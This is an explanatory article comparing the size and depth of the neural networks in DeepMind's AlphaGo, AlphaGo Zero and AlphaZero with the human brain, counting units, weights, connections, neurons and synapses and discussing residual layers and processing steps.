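# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the Human Brain: Network Size and the Limits Set by Compute

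## Neural networks, brains and the AlphaGo programs

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are board-game programs from DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence company in London. Between 2015 and 2018 they defeated leading human Go players and the strongest existing programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program uses deep neural networks to help choose its moves. These networks are mathematical functions whose design goes back to simplified models of nerve cells, which raises the question of how close they came to the human brain in size.

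The AlphaGo and AlphaZero networks have far fewer artificial neurons than the brain has real ones, and far fewer adjustable parameters than the brain has connections between neurons. But a signal passes through at least as many successive processing steps in the networks as in the brain. The computers that ran the networks performed a number of operations per second within the range of estimates for the brain, though that range is very wide.

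### Neurons, synapses and units

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to further neurons. Neurons act on one another through junctions called synapses, which differ in strength. A pulse through one synapse may push the receiving neuron strongly towards firing, while a pulse through another may barely affect it or hold it back. Neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of changes in these strengths.

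An artificial network follows the outline of this arrangement without most of the biology. Its basic element, the unit, holds a single number. To compute that number, the network multiplies the value of each input unit by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. The usual rule in the AlphaGo networks, the rectifier, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A weight, also called a parameter, is a number that training adjusts, and its role loosely resembles the strength of a synapse. Units are grouped in layers, each of which takes its input from the layer before, and a "deep" network has many layers.

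In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, 361 in all. A group of stones comes off the board when it no longer touches an empty point. The network receives the position as a stack of 19 × 19 grids. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the 17 grids used by AlphaGo Zero: eight for the current player's stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight for the opponent's, and one for the colour to move.

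This example uses only the grid that has a 1 wherever the opponent currently has a stone and a 0 elsewhere. To apply a 3×3 filter at a board point, the network centres the filter's nine weights on that point, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds the results. If the weights directly above, below, left and right of the centre are 1 and the other five are 0, the sum is the number of enemy stones touching the point. If the network then subtracts 2, a constant it can also learn, and applies the rectifier, the unit outputs zero unless at least three enemy stones touch the point. A programmer could choose these numbers by hand, but the real networks learn them in training, and most of the resulting filters need not have such a simple meaning.

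The network then applies the same nine weights at every other point of the board. Applying one small filter across a whole grid in this way is called a convolution, and it produces a new grid of 361 units, called a channel. A connection is a link from one unit to a unit in the next layer, and links that share a weight are counted separately. So the example has 361 units, nine weights and 3,249 connections (361 × 9, including links to the zeros that pad the edge of the board). A real layer applies many filters, each producing its own channel, and the number of channels is the layer's width. A filter in a later layer covers a 3×3 patch of every channel in the layer before, so it has nine weights for each of those channels.

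Weight sharing suits Go particularly well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are adjacent. Chess fits less well, since a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. A brain cannot share synapses in this way because each one is a separate physical structure with its own strength. This is one reason why comparisons with the brain differ so much depending on whether they count a network's weights or its connections.

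### From a network to a player

An evaluation is one pass of a position through the network. It produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The first AlphaGo used a policy network for the move probabilities and a separate value network for the estimate (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a single network that produces both.

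The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of future positions and spends its effort on the promising branches. Each descent of the tree is a simulation. In AlphaGo Zero it runs as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. U is a bonus for moves that look good but have had little attention: U = k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it so far, the total runs over all moves from that position, and k is a constant.
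2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program evaluates it once with the network and stores the new move probabilities.
3. It passes the estimate of the winner back up the path and updates the averages.

The bonus initially favors moves to which the network gives a high probability, but this advantage fades as those moves are visited. A move with probability 0.4 begins with four times the bonus of a move with probability 0.1, and the two bonuses are equal after three visits to the first and none to the second. When the search ends, the program picks its move according to how often the simulations visited each one.

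Much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength comes from search. Silver and colleagues measured this on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The program was rated 3,055 when it simply played the move its network considered most probable, without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Network size is therefore only a partial description of the program, which runs the network many times before each move.

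The training data come from self-play, that is, games the program plays against itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and in its first run of about three days played 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it stored the search's final probabilities, π, and, once the game was over, the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the quantity

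l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's estimate of the result, p its move probabilities and θ the full set of weights. The first term grows when the network misjudges the winner. The second grows when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third, with a small constant c, discourages large weights. The scheme works because the search usually finds much stronger moves than the bare network does. The network therefore always has a better player to imitate, and each improvement in the network strengthens the next round of search.

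The first AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict expert human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games played on an online Go server. It reached 57% accuracy, and self-play then improved it further. When Silver and colleagues tried to train the value network on the human games too, it memorised their outcomes and did poorly on new positions, so they trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. This version also averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. A rollout is a fast game played to the end with a much cruder method of choosing moves.

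### The programs and their results

DeepMind named the early versions after their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals online. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it kept some hand-made input features.

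AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Its main opponents were Stockfish, a champion chess program, and Elmo, a champion shogi program. DeepMind published two sets of results. In the 2017 preprint, each side had one minute per move. In the December 2018 journal paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, the time limit was three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

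| Program | Opponent | Result | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | Fan Hui | 5–0 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 (after 3 days of training) | Self-play only |
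| | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 (larger network, 40 days) | Self-play only |
| AlphaZero, preprint 2017 | Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | Self-play only |
| | Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | Self-play only |
| | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version (Go) | 60–40 | Self-play only |
| AlphaZero, journal paper 2018 | Stockfish (chess) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Self-play only |
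| | Elmo (shogi) | Won 91.2% of games | Self-play only |
| | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version (Go) | Won 61% of games | Self-play only |

AlphaGo's 5–0 score against Fan Hui covers only their formal games. Fan won two of their five informal games, which had a faster pace. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game.

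### Why people compared the programs with brains

A chess programmer can write down much of what makes a position good. The values of the pieces give a first estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined more than 8,000 factors to evaluate a position, according to Quanta Magazine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, reports that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go. A typical Go position also has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess.

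People nevertheless play Go very well, and the usual explanation was intuition. In *AlphaGo* (2016), his announcement of the program, DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis wrote that people play the game "primarily through intuition and feel". Taylor's *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (2016) described Go as usually considered the most intellectually demanding board game. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a research post from the week of the announcement, reported that experts had thought a computer victory over an elite professional was at least ten years away. When the victory came early, it was tempting to conclude that the program had acquired human intuition along with the skill.

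The language of the field encouraged comparisons with the brain. The first AlphaGo paper describes convolutional networks as "many layers of neurons". Popular articles used similar language. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* says that training adjusts the connections among "simulated neurons", while the magazine's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* more cautiously calls neural networks "distant descendants" of circuits in the brain.

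The comparison also had some substance. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, and Silver and colleagues called this selectiveness arguably more humanlike. But AlphaZero still considered far more moves than a person does. A graphic in *AlphaZero* that accompanied Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gives hundreds of moves per decision for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for a conventional engine.

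AlphaGo Zero also learned Go differently from humans. Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of its network on human games. That copy predicted professionals' moves correctly in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, but the self-play network was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was also late to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board and that human beginners learn almost at once. A program can evidently play well without playing like a human, and neither its strength nor its similarity to human play shows how large its network is.

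The popular descriptions gave one vague figure for the networks' size. Hassabis wrote of layers with "millions of neuron-like connections". A connection is more like a synapse than a neuron, and the phrase could refer either to weights or to the links that share them. The single filter described earlier has 361 times as many links as weights.

A useful comparison therefore has to specify its measure. Two of the measures below use the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Multiplying a unit's value by a weight and adding the product to a running sum takes two FLOP, so applying the nine-weight filter across the board takes about 6,500 FLOP.

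| Measure | In a board-game network | Nearest counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One channel's value at one board point in one layer | Neurons |
| Connections | Links between units in successive layers | Synapses |
| Weights | Learned numbers, each reused across the board in a convolution | Synapses, each with its own strength |
| Depth | Layers that a signal passes through one after another | Neurons in series between seeing and responding |
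| Operations per second | FLOP/s of the hardware during play | No direct count, only estimates of equivalent FLOP/s |
| Training compute | All FLOP spent to produce the trained network, self-play included | The brain's activity over years of learning |

Synapses appear twice because a synapse is both a link and a store of learned strength, two roles that a convolutional network separates.

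## How many units and connections the networks and the brain have

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's layers in enough detail for a reader to calculate the total numbers of units and weights, though they do not give these totals themselves. Nobody has a comparable plan of the brain, so neuroscientists estimate its totals by counting cells and synapses in tissue samples and scaling up. These estimates are uncertain by a factor of about two for neurons and about ten for synapses.

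### Counting AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in two sizes, which Silver and colleagues call the 20-block and 40-block networks. The first block in each is a single convolutional layer. The other 19 or 39 are residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The smaller network therefore has 1 + 2 × 19 = 39 convolutional layers, and the larger one has 1 + 2 × 39 = 79. Each of these layers has 256 channels and filters that cover a 3×3 patch of the board.

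The units are the easiest to count, since each channel has one unit at each of the 361 board points:

- One layer has 19 × 19 × 256 = 92,416 units.
- The smaller network has 39 × 92,416 = 3,604,224 units.
- The larger network has 79 × 92,416 = 7,300,864 units.

The number of weights in a layer depends on how many channels its filters take in. In the first layer, each filter covers a 3×3 patch of the 17 input grids and has 17 × 9 = 153 weights, so all 256 filters have 39,168 weights in total. In every later layer, each filter covers a 3×3 patch of 256 channels and has 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights, so the layer has 256 × 2,304 = 589,824 weights.

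After the last residual block, the network splits into two small "heads". The policy head produces 362 move probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and the value head estimates who will win. Most of the heads' weights are in fully connected layers, where each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer.

| Part of the network | Weights, smaller network | Weights, larger network |
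|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 39,168 | 39,168 |
| Residual blocks | 38 × 589,824 = 22,413,312 | 78 × 589,824 = 46,006,272 |
| Policy and value heads | 354,804 | 354,804 |
| Total | 22,807,284 | 46,400,244 |

The network also learns a few constants for each channel, but these number in the tens of thousands and do not affect the rounded totals of 23 and 46 million.

The networks have far more connections than units. Each unit in a residual block has 2,304 inputs, one for each weight in its filter, so a layer has 92,416 × 2,304 = 212,926,464 connections. The 38 or 78 such layers therefore have 8.1 or 16.6 billion in total. The first layer adds 14 million and the heads add less than a million. These totals include connections to the zeros that surround the board. At a corner point, for example, only four of the nine points under a filter are on the board. Without those connections, the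 totals would be about 7% lower.

### The other programs

The first AlphaGo had two separate networks, both smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. Silver and colleagues report that the policy network took in 48 grids, compared with 17 for AlphaGo Zero. Many of these held hand-made features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. The version that played Fan Hui had 192 filters in each of its first 12 layers. The first layer's filters covered a 5×5 patch, giving it 48 × 25 × 192 = 230,400 weights. The next 11 layers used 3×3 filters and had 331,776 weights each, and a final layer with a single filter produced one number for each board point. In total, the policy network had 3.9 million weights and 832,105 units.

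The value network had nearly the same layers, plus a fully connected layer of 256 units near the end. The 2016 paper describes its twelfth layer only as an additional convolution. If that layer was like the ones before it, the network had about 4.0 million weights.

AlphaGo Lee's two networks each had 12 convolutional layers of 256 channels. The published description does not give their filter sizes, so the figures below assume the same filters and input grids as in AlphaGo Fan. The AlphaZero rows assume the same layers as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, applied to the 8×8 chessboard and the 9×9 shogi board. They leave out the input layer's weights and the heads, which depend on the game. On the same assumption, AlphaZero's Go network would match the smaller AlphaGo Zero network.

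| Network | Convolutional layers × channels | Units | Weights | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, policy network | 12 × 192 | 0.83 million | 3.9 million | 1.4 billion |
| AlphaGo Fan, value network | 12 × 192 | 0.83 million | 4.0 million | 1.4 billion |
| AlphaGo Lee, each of two networks | 12 × 256 | 1.1 million | about 7 million | about 2.5 billion |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 39 × 256 | 3.6 million | 23 million | 8.1 billion |
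| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 79 × 256 | 7.3 million | 46 million | 16.6 billion |
| AlphaZero, chess | 39 × 256 | 0.64 million | about 22 million | 1.4 billion |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 39 × 256 | 0.81 million | about 22 million | 1.8 billion |

AlphaGo Master has no row because Silver and colleagues say that it shared AlphaGo Zero's design but not how many blocks it had.

The chess network has fewer units than AlphaGo Fan's policy network but more than five times as many weights. This is because the number of units grows with the area of the board, while the number of weights in a convolution does not. Using the same filters on a Go board instead of a chessboard would multiply the units by 5.6 without adding any weights to the convolutional layers. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

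Hassabis's 2016 phrase "millions of neuron-like connections" fits the number of weights in the table, not the number of connections. AlphaGo Fan's two networks had about 8 million weights in total and 2.8 billion connections.

### How many neurons the brain has

The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. They used a method called the isotropic fractionator, in which the researcher breaks the tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in small samples and scales the count up to the full volume. A stain that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, distinguishes neurons from other cells. Mixing the tissue makes small samples representative, even though cells are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others.

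The team examined four brains, from men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that four brains are too few to support such a precise figure. He used the published statistics to reconstruct the individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons. Their mean is 86.1 billion and their standard deviation is 8.1 billion. The 95% margin of error for the mean is 3.182 × 8.1 / √4, or about 13 billion, so the average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion.

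Goriely found only one other study that had counted the neurons in the whole brain. Roberto Lent's group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion, with a 95% interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch, and no one has explained the difference. The men's brains were heavier on average, 1,509 grams against 1,291, and scaling the women's average up to match would give 78.6 billion. But the five women's brains show no clear link between weight and neuron count. The second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest. Goriely also notes that not every type of neuron produces NeuN, so the method may miss some. He concludes that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

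Even this range depends on a single method. The main alternative is stereology, in which researchers count cells at systematically chosen places in thin slices of tissue, then multiply the density they find by the volume of the region. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) report that a study of 94 Danish brains found an average of 23 billion neurons in the neocortex of men and 19 billion in that of women. The neocortex makes up most of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. They also report that a study of 19 men found 109 billion granule cells, the smallest and most common type of neuron, in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Adding the two figures for men gives about 132 billion neurons, well above Goriely's upper limit. Most of the disagreement is about the cerebellum, where the 2009 study found only 69 billion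 neurons.

The cerebral cortex is a more useful comparison for a program that recognises patterns and chooses moves, because it handles much of the brain's perception and planning. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives it about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%. He also lists averages of 16.5 billion from 111 brains and 21 billion from the 94 Danish brains, both measured by stereology. The most recent count, published in 2023, used the isotropic fractionator on 43 brains and gave an average of 10.2 billion. Individuals also vary widely, with the Danish brains ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion neurons.

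These disagreements hardly matter for a comparison with AlphaGo Zero. If the brain has 61 to 99 billion neurons, it has 8,400 to 14,000 times as many neurons as the larger network has units. If it has 132 billion, the ratio is 18,000. For the cerebral cortex alone, averages of 10 to 23 billion neurons give ratios of 1,400 to 3,200. Even the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the cortex that deals mainly with vision, has about 500 times as many neurons as the larger network has units, based on Walløe and colleagues' figures of 3.6 billion for women and 4.2 billion for men.

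The same number of neurons, 7.3 million, would fill 0.2 cubic centimetres of cortex, a cube less than 6 millimetres on each side. This uses the density that Walløe and colleagues give for the frontal lobe in men, about 37 million neurons per cubic centimetre.

### Wenger's estimate

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, made a similar comparison in January 2016, the day after Google announced AlphaGo. In *Even If You Could Use 100% of your Brain*, a post on his blog Continuations, he estimated that the policy and value networks each had about 15 layers and the equivalent of about a million neurons, and he put the networks at 0.001% of the size of the brain. He warned that he had written the post in a few minutes after skimming the paper, and he invited corrections.

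The policy network has 13 layers and the value network 15, counting output layers. Each has about 830,000 units, or 0.00097% of the brain's neuron count of 86 billion, which almost exactly matches his percentage. AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had not yet shown in public, was even closer to a million units per network. The larger AlphaGo Zero network still has only 0.0085% as many units as the brain has neurons.

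Wenger's figures do not support his conclusion that a person can use only a fraction of the brain for Go. He imagined the brain's 86 billion neurons rearranged as 86,000 copies of an AlphaGo network. If each copy could choose 100 moves per second and a game lasted 150 moves, the brain could play through about 60,000 games per second. He credited each of AlphaGo's 40 search threads with 1,000 games per second, for a total of 40,000. Wenger based his conclusion on the professional's 5–0 loss despite having, by this estimate, 1.5 times AlphaGo's capacity.

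But the 1,000 games per second were rollouts, which AlphaGo played without its deep networks. Silver and colleagues report that the rollout policy chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds, or 1,500 times as long. At 3 milliseconds per move, a game of 150 moves takes nearly half a second, so the eight graphics processors in the single-machine version could have played about 18 such games per second together. Wenger's figure for the brain is also too high, because it is based on a signal passing through all 15 layers in a hundredth of a second. If each layer takes a hundredth of a second, the imaginary brain plays about 4,000 games per second.

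The two corrections raise the brain's supposed advantage from 1.5 times to more than 200 times. Wenger's conclusion still has a weakness, because it relies on rearranging a player's neurons. Those neurons already have their own connections and are used for seeing, moving, remembering and much else, so their total number does not measure spare capacity for Go. The calculation also treats a neuron as equal to a unit, although one neuron may do considerably more.

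### How many synapses the brain has

Synapses are much harder to count than neurons because they are smaller and far more numerous. The best direct counts cover only the neocortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports one such count, an average of 164 trillion synapses for five young men. The researchers divided each cerebral hemisphere they examined into four regions, took samples from each, and stained them to make the synapses visible. They measured density with the disector, a technique that counts only the synapses visible in one of two nearby slices and not in the other. This prevents large synapses, which appear in more slices than small ones, from being counted too often. They then multiplied each region's density by its volume to estimate the number of synapses.

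BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives a similar figure of 150 trillion, taken from *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) by Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues. Another entry, *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, quotes a 2005 article by the neurologist Drachman, which gives 20 billion neurons in the neocortex with an average of 7,000 synapses each. That makes 140 trillion synapses, close to the other totals.

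Drachman's article also gives a density of "about a trillion synapses per cubic centimeter of cortex", which does not match its total. According to Walløe and colleagues, the four lobes of the neocortex total 437 cubic centimetres in women and 514 in men. At a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre, they would contain 440 to 510 trillion synapses, about three times the article's total. Some researchers do use densities well above those implied by the direct counts. The computer simulation described in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, which would give 290 to 340 trillion synapses for the same volumes.

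No direct count exists for the whole brain, and the published totals are often just neurons multiplied by synapses per neuron. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found values from 1,000 to 30,000 for the second number. He halves the product on the ground that each synapse belongs to two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, this gives:

- 43 trillion synapses at 1,000 per neuron
- 430 trillion at 10,000 per neuron
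- 1,290 trillion at 30,000 per neuron

If the direct counts are right, the lowest of these totals is too low, because the neocortex alone has more than three times as many connections. The whole-brain total of 100 trillion that Nowinski cites from a standard neuroscience textbook by Kandel and colleagues would also be too low.

Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron can also give too high a total. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, says a popular figure of 700 trillion synapses comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. But the 7,000 applies to neurons in the neocortex, and most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only a handful of inputs each. AI Impacts puts the total at "probably about 10¹⁴", or 100 trillion, and notes that a commonly quoted range of 10¹⁴ to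 10¹⁵ came without a source.

That range is still reasonable, but its lower end is better supported. Direct counts put slightly more than 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex alone. A total near 10¹⁵ would require either a much higher synapse density than those counts found or a very large number of synapses outside the neocortex.

### The size of the gap

The table below shows the brain's figures divided by AlphaGo Zero's. The cortex row uses averages from different studies, and the last row uses the full range of published values for synapses per neuron.

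| Measure | AlphaGo Zero, smaller and larger | Brain | Brain ÷ smaller network | Brain ÷ larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units and neurons, whole brain | 3.6 and 7.3 million | 61–99 billion | 17,000–27,000 | 8,400–14,000 |
| Units and neurons, cerebral cortex | 3.6 and 7.3 million | 10–23 billion | 2,800–6,400 | 1,400–3,200 |
| Weights and synapses | 23 and 46 million | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 4.4–44 million | 2.2–22 million |
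| Connections and synapses | 8.1 and 16.6 billion | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 12,000–120,000 | 6,000–60,000 |
| Inputs per unit and synapses per neuron | 2,304 in both | 1,000–30,000 | 0.4–13 | 0.4–13 |

The gap between the networks and the brain is about 360 times as large when measured in weights as when measured in connections, because each weight in a convolutional layer is shared by 361 connections. The ratio for the whole network is slightly lower, at 355 for the smaller version and 358 for the larger, because the fully connected layers in the heads do not share weights.

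If the smaller AlphaGo Zero network used separate filters at every board point instead of sharing them, it would need about 8.1 billion weights instead of 23 million, although each evaluation would take exactly as many multiplications. If each unit were also connected to all 92,416 units in the layer before, instead of only those in a 3×3 patch, a single layer would have 8.5 billion weights. That is more than all 39 layers together would need with separate 3×3 filters at every point.

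AlphaGo Zero and the brain are similar only in the number of inputs per unit. A unit in AlphaGo Zero has 2,304 inputs, and an average neuron in the neocortex has about 7,000 synapses, about three times as many. So the brain has more connections almost entirely because it has more neurons.

There is no biological reason for the similarity. The figure of 2,304 is nine board points multiplied by 256 channels, and DeepMind could have chosen other values for both. AlphaGo Fan, with 192 channels, had 1,728 inputs per unit in most of its layers. The inputs are also arranged differently. A unit in AlphaGo Zero takes input from one in 40 of the units in the layer before it. A neuron with 7,000 synapses can receive signals from at most about one in three million of the neurons in the neocortex, and the real share is smaller because two neurons may share several synapses.

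### Is a synapse like a weight or a connection?

The brain has thousands of times as many synapses as the larger network has connections, and millions of times as many as it has weights, so the choice of measure matters. A synapse resembles a connection because it carries signals, and a weight because learning changes its strength. In a convolutional network, training cannot change the strength of one connection without changing the 360 others that share its weight.

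The number of weights is therefore the better figure to use for questions about how much a system can learn. A network with 46 million weights has 46 million numbers to adjust, however many times it uses each one in an evaluation. The number of connections is more useful for questions about how much signalling happens at once, since every connection requires its own multiplication.

However, comparing synapses with weights probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge. The brain needs a separate detector for each place where it has to detect a pattern. The visual cortex, for example, contains many neurons that respond to the same kind of edge in different parts of the visual field. Their synapses must repeat much of the same information, which a convolutional network would store once. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has 7.3 million units but only 79 × 256 = 20,224 different filters in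 its convolutional layers, because it applies each filter at every point on the board. No one knows how much of the brain's wiring is repetition of this kind, or therefore how many synapses should count as one weight.

A synapse and a weight may also hold different amounts of information. A weight in a neural network is usually a 32-bit number during training, which allows for more than four billion values. The strength of a synapse fluctuates and is unlikely to be nearly as precise. The assumption most favourable to the network is that each synapse stores just one bit, meaning that it is either strong or weak. In that case, 10¹⁴ synapses store 12.5 terabytes, while the larger network's 46.4 million weights take up about 186 megabytes at 32 bits each. The brain would still store about 67,000 times as much. With five bits per synapse, enough for 32 levels of strength, the ratio would be about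 340,000, and with 10¹⁵ such synapses it would be 3.4 million.

These figures cover only the strengths of the synapses. The pattern of connections can also hold information, because neurons form and lose synapses over a lifetime, partly as a result of learning. AlphaGo Zero's designers fixed that pattern in advance with a short rule: each unit takes input from a 3×3 patch of every channel in the previous layer. A map of the brain's wiring would have to list the synapses one by one. Nowinski calculates that each entry would need 14 bytes: five to identify each of the two neurons and two for each of the points where they meet. For 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, the list would fill about 6 petabytes, or 32 million times the space needed for the larger network's weights. However, much of the detail in such a complete map may make no difference to what a person knows or can do.

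## How the depth of the networks compares with processing in the brain

The brain has thousands of times as many neurons as AlphaGo Zero's networks have units, but the networks are at least as deep. A position passes through 39 or 79 convolutional layers in series, depending on the network. The policy head adds two layers and the value head adds three. The pathway that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects has only about six brain areas in series. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a brain area does more than a single layer and can process the same signal repeatedly.

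### What the layers do on a Go board

With 3×3 filters, the value of a unit in the first layer depends only on stones up to one point away. A unit in the second layer takes its inputs from first-layer units up to one point away, so its value can depend on stones up to two points away, a 5×5 patch. This patch is the unit's receptive field. Each further layer extends it by one point in every direction, so after n layers it measures (2n + 1) × (2n + 1) points.

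Opposite edges of a Go board are 18 steps apart, so a stone on the right edge can affect a unit on the left edge only after 18 layers. Eighteen layers also connect opposite corners, because the filters also cover diagonal neighbours. A unit at the centre needs only nine layers to cover the whole board.

| Network | Reach in each direction after the last 3×3 layer | Steps from edge to edge | Reach ÷ steps |
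|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, policy network | 13 points | 18 | 0.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 39 points | 18 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 79 points | 18 | 4.4 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 39 points | 7 | 5.6 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 39 points | 8 | 4.9 |

The first layer of AlphaGo Fan's policy network had 5×5 filters, so its output at each point used information from up to two points away in every direction. Each of the next 11 layers extended that distance by one point, to a total of 13. Only the 81 points in the middle of the board were close enough to every edge for the network to use information from the whole board. When it rated moves nearer the edges, its only information from the far side came from hand-made input features, such as the number of empty points next to a long group.

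The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has at least the 36 layers needed for information to cross the board and return. Ladders show why this could be useful. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with every move, and the defender's group runs diagonally across the board. If the defender already has a stone in the group's path, the group may escape. Information about that stone has to cross the board before the network can evaluate the group, and the group's fate then affects the value of moves elsewhere.

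Silver and colleagues do not explain why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late. The size of its receptive field cannot be the reason, because it was large enough to cover a ladder. Ladders may be difficult because each move depends on the one before, which makes the outcome hard to predict without playing the sequence out.

The receptive field measures how far information can travel but not how much of it arrives. The fully connected layers in the policy and value heads also link all parts of the board. Before those layers, however, the policy head reduces the 256 channels at each point to two numbers, and the value head reduces them to one. Any detailed comparison of distant stones therefore has to happen in the convolutional layers.

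### How residual connections make such depth trainable

Training involves calculating how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. The calculation works backwards from the output, and in a plain network each layer multiplies the training signal by some factor. If the typical factor is 0.8, the signal shrinks to about one six-thousandth of its size over 39 layers and to one 45-millionth over 79, so the early layers learn almost nothing. If the typical factor is above one, the signal grows out of control.

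A residual block computes

output = x + F(x)

where x is the block's input and F is the result of its two convolutional layers. If x changes slightly, the output changes by the same amount plus whatever F contributes. The factor for the block is therefore 1 + F′ instead of F′, where F′ is the rate at which F changes with x. When F′ is small, a plain network would almost lose the signal, but the residual block passes it back nearly unchanged. (AlphaGo Zero applies a rectifier after the addition, so this holds only where the sum is positive.)

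The shortcut also solves a problem researchers had found in deep networks, where adding more layers could increase the error even on the training examples. This surprised them because the extra layers could in principle have copied their input and left the result unchanged. Ordinary layers have difficulty learning to copy, but a residual block copies its input whenever F is zero, so training only has to find useful corrections to x. AlphaGo Zero also uses batch normalisation after each convolution, which rescales the values in each channel to a standard range and helps keep signals from fading or growing.

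In 2014 the deepest successful networks had 20 to 30 layers. Residual networks for image recognition appeared in 2015, and *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) mentions one with 1,202 layers. DeepMind adopted the design for AlphaGo Zero, which made the program much stronger as well as deeper. The longest route through the larger AlphaGo Zero network is 79 layers, but shortcuts let a signal bypass any of its residual blocks.

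### How many steps the brain takes

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people can recognise a picture or react to a simple event within a few hundred milliseconds. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded that the brain must complete such tasks in about 100 successive steps. For example, a 300-millisecond response allows 100 steps of 3 milliseconds each. Billions of neurons can work in parallel during each step, but there is no time for a long chain of instructions.

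*Computing with structured connectionist networks* describes this "hundred-step-rule" as a major constraint on any model of behaviour. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks. AlphaGo Zero's networks satisfy the rule, since an evaluation takes at most 82 layers. The paper also argues from the same timing that one neuron can send another at most a few bits of information. A unit in an artificial network normally passes on a more precise number.

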